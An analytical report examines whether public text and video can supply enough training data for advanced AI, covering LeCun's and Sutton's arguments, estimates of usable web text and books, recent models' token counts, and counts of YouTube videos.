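The figure of 20 megabytes a second may overstate how much the child takes in. A comment under a forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who puts the visual system's information input at under 1 megabyte a second. That would cut the child's total to less than 6 × 10^13 bytes, at most about three times the model's text. The comparison is a little unfair to LeCun, because Chollet's figure seems to refer to the signal after compression,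 and compression would shrink the text too. LeCun has also changed his own comparison. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each. The training text for single models is getting close to that amount. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3, which is about 7 × 10^13 bytes at LeCun's 2 bytes per token.

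The ratio has fallen from 50 to 1, but LeCun draws the same conclusion, which suggests that his case never depended much on the ratio. In the newer version he puts more emphasis on the kind of data, which he describes as redundant but rich in information about how the world works.

Counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a learner can get from data, and LeCun's totals include both repetition and useless detail. If a child stares at a bedroom wall for a minute, the optic nerve carries 1,200 megabytes at LeCun's rate, as much as 200 million words of text, and nearly all of it repeats what the child saw a second earlier. Much of the rest is useless detail. LeCun himself says that a learner must discard whatever it can't predict (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). When a camera pans across a room, for example, no system could predict the exact texture of the carpet that comes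 into view.

LeCun could reply that redundancy is useful, because a stream without any would look like random noise and nobody could learn from it. The path of a falling ball is redundant because the ball obeys a rule, and the child learns that rule. This is fair, but it is a reason not to count bytes, since a child may need only a few hundred falling objects to learn the rule. Counting bytes also gives the wrong answer for children blind from birth, who become just as intelligent without any visual data.

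### What text leaves out about the world

A better objection, which Fridman raised in the interview, is that language is already compressed. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" summarises a great many observations in very few bytes. Perhaps a model could work out how the physical world behaves from enough sentences like that.

LeCun answered that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though the reality could be a simulation. He thinks language describes people's perceptions and mental models only approximately, and that much thinking doesn't involve it. For instance, people don't need words to imagine a water bottle turned 90 degrees. He also pointed out that language models can pass the bar exam, yet no AI system can learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old does.

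These examples are better evidence about robots than about intellectual work. If a system can pass a bar exam but can't load a dishwasher, that is some evidence that legal reasoning needs less physical understanding than LeCun supposes. For his argument to cover desk jobs, reasoning and planning must depend on the same kind of mental model as physical tasks do. His 2024 claim that language models "can't really reason" has held up poorly, since by September 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check many of the answers.

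There is also direct evidence that text carries a good deal of information about the visual world. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single type of text, such as code, law or food writing. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a network already trained to turn images into numbers, and trained the combination on a modest set of images with captions and instructions. The type of text clearly affected how well the models later answered questions about pictures. The models that did best on tests of spatial understanding, counting and similar skills had learned from code, mathematics and academic writing, or from texts rich in visual description.

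Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mostly from text that involves reasoning, and keeps improving as a model trains on more of it. Text that describes how things look is also crucial, but a small amount gives most of the benefit. The ability to perceive fine detail depends more on the vision encoder and the later training with images. So the text-only models had learned something useful about the visual world, but they still needed training with images before they could interpret pictures. Questions about still pictures don't test whether a model can predict what happens when someone knocks over a glass.

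LeCun's complaint about text doesn't apply to all public data, because people have also published a lot of video. He told Manyika, "if we can do video, we can do everything," but he thinks we lack a suitable method for learning from it. He says predicting the next frame pixel by pixel works badly, so a system should learn an abstract description of the scene and predict how that changes. On this point he is close to the people who think public data could be enough with a better learning method.

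LeCun's view of actions makes it harder to tell whether he thinks public data could be enough. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A video shows what happened, but not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Infants of about eight months find this out by repeatedly throwing toys off their highchairs to see whether they all fall. But experiments are not always necessary. As LeCun also told Manyika, astronomers worked out how the planets move without being able to touch one.

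### Acting and seeing the consequences

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks this kind of trial and error is the foundation of intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that language models learn to mimic people and can predict what a person would say, but that understanding the world means predicting what will happen. He also objects that their training includes no goal. Without one, he says, no answer is right or wrong, so the model can't find out during ordinary use whether it said the right thing.

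The contrast between what people say and what happens seems too sharp, because people also write down what happened, in laboratory reports, accident investigations and bug reports that record whether the fix worked. If a sentence begins "When we heated the sample to 400 degrees, it", predicting the rest well requires some knowledge of chemistry. Sutton also says that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. That is broadly true after release, but pretraining adjusts a model's parameters in response to prediction errors.

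His view has better support in the difference between watching and acting. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, divide learning into these two modes, and say that systems which only observe struggle to tell correlation from cause. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
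|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but an observer who sees only the bottom row would think it kills people. If the doctors gave it to all 200 patients, 22.5% would die, compared with 30% if they gave it to nobody. A learner who could assign the drug at random would discover that it helps without knowing how ill anyone was.

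But the public record contains many experiments, including randomised drug trials. Someone who reads the report of a trial learns what the drug does without having treated anyone, and in principle a model can do the same. However, no record can contain the consequences of the learner's own actions, and its own mistakes matter most here. A trainee pilot who has only watched good pilots has never seen the situations that a beginner's errors lead to. After the first error, the trainee is in an unfamiliar situation, where a second is more likely. More film of good pilots would help only a little, because good pilots rarely get into those situations. Dupoux and colleagues make the related point that, for AI systems in general, a larger training set can't remove the mismatch between training data and real life, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases that the data didn't.

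Learning only by acting has serious drawbacks too. Dupoux and colleagues say that learning even a simple task this way often takes a very large number of attempts and requires a clear measure of success, which real settings seldom provide. They want systems to combine learning by watching with learning by acting. A system that has watched a lot has already learned something about which features of a situation matter, so it has fewer actions to try.

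Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Sutton make the fullest case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system that learns only from people will become an "echo chamber" of what people already know. An AI trained 5,000 years ago on the thinking of the time might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world. The same problem arises when experts rate a system's answers before anyone has tried them. A cook who only reads a new cake recipe might reject it because it looks wrong, even if people who ate the cake would find it better.

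This is mainly an argument about *superhuman* ability. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level". A system that could do this for all human abilities might come close to the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult. It would fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because a merely competent actuary doesn't outperform a 90th-percentile one.

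Patel asked Sutton why a model couldn't start by imitating people and then learn from experience, as people themselves do. Patel said nobody in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so young hunters copy their elders and make small changes. Sutton accepted the example, but called such learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That may be right about intelligence in general, but it is much less convincing about law or accounting, where most of what a professional knows came from other people.

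Sutton would not start with language models because, he says, researchers who build on human knowledge have tended to get locked into that approach, and methods that learn from experience have then overtaken them. He admits that he is speculating about why this happens. His paper with Silver is more favorable to starting with human data. Its main recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. If other fields worked the same way, human data could still be enough as raw material.

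Sutton also argues that nobody can teach a system everything in advance, because the world is too big. New employees become useful by learning what their particular clients like and how their company works. This is a good argument against systems that can't keep learning after release, but a weak one against using public data to prepare a system for a job, because new employees don't know those things on their first day either.

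### Finished work without the working

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, which call for different remedies:

- **Quantity.** The developer needs more of the same kind of data, such as more Wikipedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality.** The developer needs better examples of skills that the data already shows, such as careful step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Removing poor material also helps.
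- **Coverage.** The data doesn't show the skill or knowledge at all. Forethought's examples are how to operate the machines in a factory and how an expert builds a financial model in Excel, step by step, when the data contains only finished models.

The Excel example shows why a developer can't fix poor coverage with more data of the same kind. A finished spreadsheet contains formulas and assumptions, such as 4% annual growth. It usually doesn't show that the analyst first tried 7%, noticed that this implied an absurd market share, and called a colleague to ask what was realistic. Another million finished spreadsheets would leave out the same things. Scientific papers, similarly, rarely describe the months researchers spent on ideas that failed.

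Developers seem to take the problem seriously. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. LeCun doubts that anyone can keep filling gaps this way, because users can ask an endless range of questions and expert answers become extremely expensive.

The gap is much smaller in some fields than in others. Programmers publish the history of their changes, discuss failed approaches in public and post error messages along with the fix. Mathematicians sometimes work through problems together on public websites. Far less of this material exists for auditing or commercial negotiation, where confidentiality gives people a reason not to publish their drafts.

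A model can also infer part of the process from the finished work. The formulas in a spreadsheet show which cells depend on which others, and so roughly the order in which someone could have built it. If a computer can check the result, the model can search for its own method without knowing the one a person used. Judgement is harder to recover, such as why an analyst distrusted one sales figure and accepted another. Textbooks explain some of this, but their examples are usually tidier than the cases people meet at work.

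Forethought counters that the size of the coverage problem depends on the learner. Today's methods might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. A learner as sample-efficient as a person would need far fewer, and could use messy ones. If the public record contained 1,000 useful examples of some task, a method that needed a million would have far too few, but one that needed 100 would have more than enough.

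This reply is strong for skills that public data shows rarely or badly, but weaker for skills it doesn't show at all, because greater efficiency reduces the number of examples a learner needs without creating new ones. People combine skills they already have to do some tasks they have never seen anyone perform, and a better learner might do the same. Someone would have to make new recordings of the remaining tasks. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome other firms' reluctance to share these recordings by paying very high prices, or by training a separate system that works only for the company that supplied the data.

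Forethought expects the efficient learner to come from AI systems that have already taken over AI research, but public data on AI research also has gaps. Plenty of code is published, but much less material shows good research taste, such as how an experienced researcher decides which experiment is worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, Forethought thinks developers may have to build training data for most parts of the research process, possibly by recording researchers' screens. AI companies could do this more easily than they could record auditors or factory workers, because they already employ the researchers.

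## How much usable public text exists

Researchers can estimate how much public text exists, though they can't count the skills it leaves out. The usual reference point is the estimate of 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues made in 2024. They multiplied together a few quantities, some of which are much less certain than others.

### Counting the indexed web

The calculation starts from the number of web pages in Google's index. Google doesn't publish this number, so it was estimated from word frequencies. If a word appears on 1% of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Repeating this with 100 words, from common to rare, gave a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The estimate also depends on the source of the result counts, which came from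 Google's search service for programmers. Google's ordinary search page showed about half as many results.

An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the formatting code is gone, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So the raw stock is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Replacing each number with a range and simulating the result many times gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The median is probably higher than the simple product because the ranges are lopsided. For example, bytes per token range from 2 to 5, with most of that range below 4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count, since the range for text per page is only 6,100 to 8,200 bytes.

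Common Crawl is smaller than its page count suggests because its crawlers visit many pages repeatedly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives its size as over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. Villalobos and colleagues counted 75 billion unique addresses, which they estimated to contain about 130 trillion tokens, a quarter of their estimate for the indexed web.

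As a check, they also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion over the whole history of the internet. The total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web. It also suggests that search engines can't reach most of what people write online.

The indexed web may not be growing much. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people publish new pages every day. Old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, since 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also be limiting the size of its index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year.

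### How much of it is worth training on

Much of this raw text is junk or duplication. Villalobos and colleagues think developers could use between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text without making their models much worse. They rely partly on an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023), who filtered part of Common Crawl down to 20% and then got the best model by discarding half of what remained. Adding the discarded half back seemed to help no more than repeating the half they kept.

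Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repeating the remaining text in training then multiplies its value by 3 to 5. Taking 20% of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by 4 gives about 410 trillion. Their own estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the difference is well within their uncertainty.

The 300 trillion figure includes repeated uses of the same text. Dividing it by the factor for repetition leaves 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable writing.

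Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) reached a slightly higher figure by adding up separate sources. Its upper limit for high-quality public text in all languages is 100 to 200 trillion tokens. This is only mild support, because the largest part of the total is web text that Common Crawl misses, and the post calls its reasoning for that part "extremely crude". The post included this text only after readers of the first version wrote in to say that Common Crawl was far from complete.

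FineWeb, an open collection of filtered English text from Common Crawl, suggests a lower figure. It has 15 trillion tokens, but its creators left in many duplicates because removing them all produced worse models. Educating Silicon estimates that removing every duplicate would leave 3 to 4 trillion tokens. About 45% of Common Crawl is in English, so applying the same standard to every language would leave perhaps 7 to 9 trillion, or 5 to 7% of Common Crawl, which is below the 10–40% range. The same percentage of the indexed web would be about 26 to 35 trillion tokens, or 100 to 140 trillion after multiplying by 4 for repetition.

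This calculation is crude because it relies on one team's filters, and other teams might keep more text. But treating duplicates more strictly is enough to bring the total near the bottom of the interval that Villalobos and colleagues published. It also means that a developer who trains once on FineWeb has already repeated the distinct text about four times on average, so the 15 trillion tokens already include most of the benefit expected from repetition.

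### Why the 2022 estimate was much lower

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate for the total amount of text was about 740 trillion words, which is more than they later estimated for the indexed web. They classed nearly all of it as low-quality, and their method for estimating the high-quality part kept that estimate small.

"Will we run out of data?" (2022) estimated that there were 9 trillion words of usable text, or about 11 trillion tokens, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion words. The paper assumed that curated sources would make up 30 to 50% of any good training set, so developers couldn't use more web pages without also adding more curated text, such as books. It therefore added up the books, papers and code available in digital form and scaled up the total to account for other sources.

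The assumption that training requires curated text failed when researchers found that well-filtered web pages could replace it. Developers have since trained single models on three times as many tokens as the entire stock of high-quality text in 2022, although some of those tokens are repeated or synthetic. Which web text counts as high quality therefore depends on how it is filtered, and better filters could change the total again. With better filters, developers might also find that they get better results from less text.

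*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted when high-quality text would be used up. Its median dates were in early and mid-2024, depending on the method, but the range of likely dates extended to late 2025, which the paper summarised as "before 2026". People quote both 2024 and 2026 as the predicted date.

### Books, papers and code

Most of the text that people think of as knowledge makes up a small part of these totals. The figures below come from Educating Silicon, except the one for Wikipedia, which is a rough calculation based on the number and typical length of its articles.

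| Source | Basis of the estimate | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7 million articles of about 700 words | 0.006 |
| Patents | 21 million grants and applications | 0.2 |
| Public code | The Stack v2, an open collection | 0.8 |
| Academic papers | 180 million papers of about 4,500 words | 1 |
| Pirate book libraries | 31 million books | 3.9 |
| Google Books | 40 million scanned books | 4.8 |
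| Every book ever published | 180 million titles | 21 |

A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than a century to finish English Wikipedia. Yet it would make up only about one part in 5,500 of a training set of 33 trillion tokens. Including other languages would make the encyclopedic share several times larger but still tiny, so developers who need another ten trillion tokens can't get them from reference works.

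Wikipedia, patents, public code, papers and both collections of digitised books add up to less than 11 trillion tokens, even if no book is in both collections. Estimates of the book total vary a lot. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues counted only 10 to 30 million e-books, which gave at most 1.8 trillion words. The two sources' estimates for academic papers are close.

Llama 3's training data suggests that developers have already used some of the best material heavily. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), about 17% of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens were code. That is 2.7 trillion tokens, more than three times the size of The Stack v2. Meta may have collected more code than the makers of The Stack did, but it seems unlikely to have found three times as much without repeating some or keeping near-copies.

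### When developers would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and weighted them equally. The simpler projection extends the past trend. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The other projection uses expected growth in computation and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to estimate how much text developers would want. Combining the two gives a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

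Villalobos and colleagues say the stock of public text would allow a compute-optimal training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations. They give two figures for the stock, 300 trillion and 400 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6D²/r, where C is operations, D is tokens and r is tokens per parameter, can be used to check the estimate. With r = 20, it gives 4.8 × 10^28 operations for 400 trillion tokens, which is close to their estimate, but only 2.7 × 10^28 for 300 trillion. They use 400 trillion for the year when demand catches up with supply, so growth of the web between 2024 and 2028 may explain part of the difference.

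Either figure is far beyond the training runs for which public estimates exist. Villalobos and colleagues cite about 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest models of early 2024, a thousandth of what the stock would allow. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as having 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, so the main part of its training took about 10^25 operations. The largest American models have probably used far more. Nesov thought a run of 4 × 10^27 operations was possible in 2026, which would be about a twelfth of 5 × 10^28.

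These comparisons make the limit look further away than it is, because developers don't follow the rule of 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 670 tokens for each active parameter. Its training run used a ninth as many tokens as the effective stock contains, but only one five-thousandth of the computation that the stock would allow under that rule. If DeepSeek scaled up at the same ratio, it would reach 300 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10^26 operations. A developer short of text would choose a lower ratio and accept a model that costs more to run. Villalobos and colleagues expected some overtraining. They thought a factor of five was reasonable, and calculated that it would bring the date forward to 2027.

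Finding more text would do little to delay the shortage. If developers could also use the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps, the raw stock would grow to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. They imagine 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, which would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about as much distinct text as the usable web contains, but people can't write well at that pace all year.

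Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised its central estimate for text since 2024, though it has published a much wider range for all kinds of data. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, it projects that the indexed web will grow by half by 2030 and that images, audio and video could triple the data available. After allowing for uncertainty about quality and repetition, it estimates the total at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The top of this range is 50 times the bottom and would allow a training run more than 3,000 times as large.

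### What recent models train on

Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish how many training tokens they used. The table adds newer figures to those already given for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout. The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 figures come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), and the rest come from the developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4*, *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

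| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 |

If training sets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would now have about 58 trillion. None of these models was trained on more than 40 trillion, and none of the 2026 models was trained on as many as Llama 4 Scout. So demand for text, at least among open developers, seems to be growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. That would delay the date when training sets use all the available public text.

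The table doesn't show why these developers don't use more text. They may have too little computing power, or may prefer to spend it on reinforcement learning. They may also have found that the next ten trillion tokens of web text aren't worth the computing power needed to train on them, which would mean the shortage of good text has already begun. The table also doesn't cover the strongest closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they use more than 10 trillion tokens.

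The counts are also not fully comparable. Motif 3's developers built a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which can merge several common words into a single token. They say their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared. Training tokens also don't all come from human writing. For example, the A.X K2 total includes synthetic data, some of it from other developers' open models. The amount of distinct human text is smaller than each of these counts, probably much smaller in some cases.

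### Text that developers can't use or don't want

All these estimates count a page as available if a search engine can find it. A developer who respects site owners' wishes has less text to use. Terms of service already restricted 45% of the web collection C4 in 2024. If the same share of the whole stock were off limits, the largest compute-optimal training run would shrink by 70%, because computation grows with the square of the data. But developers would use up the stock only about eight months sooner at the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Restrictions also limit access to new text more than old, since a developer who crawled a site before it closed may still have the earlier copy.

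Avoiding copyright disputes altogether would leave very little text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It has 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each. That is a few per cent of the usable web, and less than any model in the table used. The Common Pile replaced the Pile, an earlier collection criticised for including pirated books.

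Court rulings have so far mattered most for books. Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling allowed Anthropic to train on books but didn't excuse its pirated copies, and Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, about $3,000 a book. At that price, the 31 million books in pirate libraries would cost over $90 billion. Buying 31 million printed books at $30 each would cost less than $1 billion, plus the work of scanning them. If other courts follow Alsup, books will become more expensive to use, but a company that spends billions on training could still afford them. A ruling against training itself would be a much bigger problem for such a company.

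Some public text is expensive or difficult to collect. Educating Silicon estimates that US federal court filings contain 2.7 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as all academic papers, and anyone may read them. But the courts charge 10 cents a page, so downloading all the filings would cost around $1 billion. Google's scanned books are valuable to Google, but other developers can't crawl them. Many academic papers are behind paywalls, and most are PDFs, which Common Crawl largely misses.

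Machine-written text is a growing problem for anyone trying to collect more human writing. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 36.5 trillion a year. That is more text than DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Most of it presumably stayed in private conversations, but some ended up on public web pages.

DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data, partly to avoid model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on the output of earlier models. Such filters inevitably make mistakes, and a stricter one lets less machine text through but discards more human writing. Old crawls contain little machine text, so the problem affects the growth of the stock of usable text much more than its present size. The web could double over the next few years without adding much human writing.

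Usable text is also very unevenly spread across languages. Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl contains 18 trillion tokens of good text in all languages other than English combined, before full removal of duplicates. Chinese seems particularly scarce for a language with so many speakers. None of the seven websites that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists among the most frequent in Common Crawl is Chinese. Chinese speakers write a great deal online, but much of it is on platforms that ordinary crawlers can't read. Weibo, a Chinese social network, may have 38 trillion tokens of posts, more than twice the good non-English text in Common Crawl, though few posts are likely to be as useful as a textbook.

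It isn't clear how much the web's mix of languages differs from Common Crawl's. One survey that Villalobos and colleagues cite puts English at only 20% of web content, compared with 45% of Common Crawl. If so, the indexed web could be 2.25 times as large as they estimated, with most of the extra text in languages other than English. A model can learn general skills such as algebra or programming from English text and use them in Chinese. But to learn how a provincial Chinese tax office applies its rules, it would need text that was probably published only in Chinese, if at all.

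## How much public video exists and how much of it teaches

Developers who run short of text can turn to video, either by transcribing the speech or by training on the pictures. YouTube alone has between 2 and 3 billion hours of public video. Transcribing all of it would produce at most about 30 trillion tokens, and probably far fewer. The number of tokens the pictures are worth is much less certain and could vary by a factor of about a hundred.

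### Counting videos by guessing addresses

YouTube offers no way to draw a random sample of its videos, and its search results favour popular ones. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst instead sampled videos by guessing their addresses at random. In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman (2023) compares the method to dialling random phone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use.

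Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, which stands for a number between zero and 2^64, or about 18.4 quintillion. A researcher who tries identifiers at random can estimate the total from the hits:

videos ≈ 2^64 × (videos found ÷ identifiers tried)

Very few identifiers lead to a video, but YouTube's search ignores capitalization, so one query can cover many identifiers. With shortcuts like this, each query covered about 32,000 identifiers, and about one query in 50,000 found a video. That is one video per 1.6 billion identifiers, which implies about 11.5 billion videos. These figures are rounded, but the result is close to the roughly 10 billion public videos that *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) estimated for the end of 2022.

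The team needed months of computing to find about 10,000 videos this way. It has since switched to a faster method that relies on a quirk of YouTube's search engine. Searching for the first few characters of an identifier returns videos whose identifiers start with those characters followed by a hyphen. The team checked that the new samples resembled those from the slower method.

Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, estimate that YouTube had about 15 billion public videos in mid-2024, with an average length of 558 seconds, for a total of 2.3 billion hours. In 2025 YouTube announced that it had "over 20 billion uploaded videos". The researchers reran their scripts the next day and got 19.4 billion. The two figures agree well, given that YouTube's may include private or deleted videos, which the sampling leaves out.

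At the same average length, 19.4 billion videos would total 3 billion hours. The true figure is probably a little lower, because uploads are getting shorter.

### What the typical video is

The typical YouTube video is very different from the ones most people watch. The median video has 41 views, and about 4% have none. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), researchers watched part of their sample, sorted it by hand, and found that nearly 30% of the videos were about video games and about 3% were religious. They also found homework assignments, class lectures and recorded Zoom meetings. Zuckerman and McGrady add classified ads, family birthdays and condo board meetings.

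Most videos are also short. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, found median lengths of 119 seconds for videos in English, 148 in Spanish, 98 in Russian and 29 in Hindi. They attribute the shorter Hindi videos mainly to India's 2020 ban on TikTok, after which people seem to have moved their short videos to YouTube.

About 12% of English videos are longer than 20 minutes, and these must contain at least 60% of the total running time. The average English video lasts 635 seconds, and the shorter videos would contribute only 253 of those seconds even if each were as long as its published length bracket allows. A developer looking for long explanations could therefore skip the shorter videos and still keep most of the footage.

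YouTube is growing much faster than the indexed web, which Villalobos and colleagues think grows by at most 10% a year. YouTube grew from 10 billion videos at the end of 2022 to 15 billion in mid-2024, or about 31% a year. The number of hours is growing more slowly, since English videos uploaded in 2023 averaged 460 seconds, compared with 635 for all English videos.

### From frames to tokens

A video is a series of still pictures, called frames, usually with sound. To feed it to a model, a developer typically picks some frames, cuts each one into small squares and has a network turn each square into a token. A frame of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Larger squares or fewer frames give fewer tokens, so the number of tokens in an hour of video depends on the developer's choices, while a page of text has a roughly fixed number.

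Villalobos and colleagues tried to estimate how many tokens of text hold as much information as one frame of video. They started from an earlier estimate that a picture contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text. Image networks often use hundreds of tokens per picture, but much of that is probably redundant. The researchers took the geometric mean of these two extremes, about 30, and counted one picture per second of video. On this basis, they put the world's stock of video at 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice their estimate for text on the indexed web.

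At 30 tokens a second, 1,350 trillion tokens is 12.5 billion hours of video. But this doesn't match the other numbers in their calculation:

- People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. Ten years at that rate gives 2.6 billion hours.
- YouTube receives 7% of internet traffic. If it also has 7% of all video, the world total is 37.5 billion hours.
- At 30 tokens a second, 37.5 billion hours comes to 4,050 trillion tokens, three times the published total.

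The published total matches a rate of 10 tokens a second almost exactly, so the calculation probably used that rate by mistake. The paper also says 2 × 10^17 seconds of video would be about 1,000 times the current stock, which fits a stock of 37.5 billion hours better than one of 12.5 billion.

The table gives the token totals for each number of hours. The two outer footage columns use a tenth and ten times as many tokens per frame as Villalobos and colleagues did. The transcript column assumes continuous speech.

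| Hours of video | Transcript | Footage, 3 tokens a second | Footage, 30 a second | Footage, 300 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion (YouTube, mid-2024) | 26 trillion | 25 trillion | 250 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| 12.5 billion (published total at 30 a second) | 140 trillion | 135 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| 37.5 billion (from the paper's inputs) | 420 trillion | 405 trillion | 4,050 trillion | 40,500 trillion |

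The first row is by far the most reliable. The estimate of 2.6 billion hours for YouTube, based on the upload rate, is close to the 2.3 billion from random sampling. The extrapolation from YouTube to the whole internet is weak because it assumes that a site's share of video matches its share of traffic, and a lot of traffic goes to search engines, shops and other sites that host little video. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not be exactly true.

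A proper count of videos on other platforms would help. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample TikTok. TikTok's video identifiers include the time of posting, which narrows the search, but collecting a sample still takes months, compared with a few hours for YouTube.

The choice of row has a modest effect on the date when developers run out of data. Suppose the same share of video as of text is usable, and training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. Adding 4,050 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion on the indexed web would delay the shortage by about two and a half years. Adding 1,350 trillion would delay it by a year and a half, and adding YouTube's 250 trillion by less than six months.

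All these figures for footage count each second as a new picture, which tends to overcount. If a lecturer leaves a slide up for two minutes, this method counts it 120 times, for a total of 3,600 tokens. An hour's lecture with 30 slides would count as 108,000 tokens, but counting each slide once would give only 900, less than a tenth of the tokens in the lecturer's speech. Movement matters far more in a demonstration of how to plane a door, because the viewer needs to see how the hands move from one second to the next.

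### What transcripts would yield

Tokens are easier to count in transcripts than in footage. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute. At 150 words a minute and 0.8 words per token, an hour of continuous speech gives about 11,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for an hour of video at 30 tokens a second. They allow that nearly all the useful information in video could be in the speech, in which case their estimate would be far too high.

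The estimate of 26 trillion tokens for YouTube is an upper limit, because many videos contain music, game noises or silence instead of speech. The four-language study gives a rough idea of how many have clear speech. McGrady and colleagues used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, to identify the language of each video, and used checks by speakers of each language to set the minimum confidence for accepting a label. Of about 142,000 videos that Whisper assigned to the four languages, 48% met that minimum. Among those labelled English, only 36% did. Music and background noise are likely reasons for failure, but some of the rejected videos certainly contain speech.

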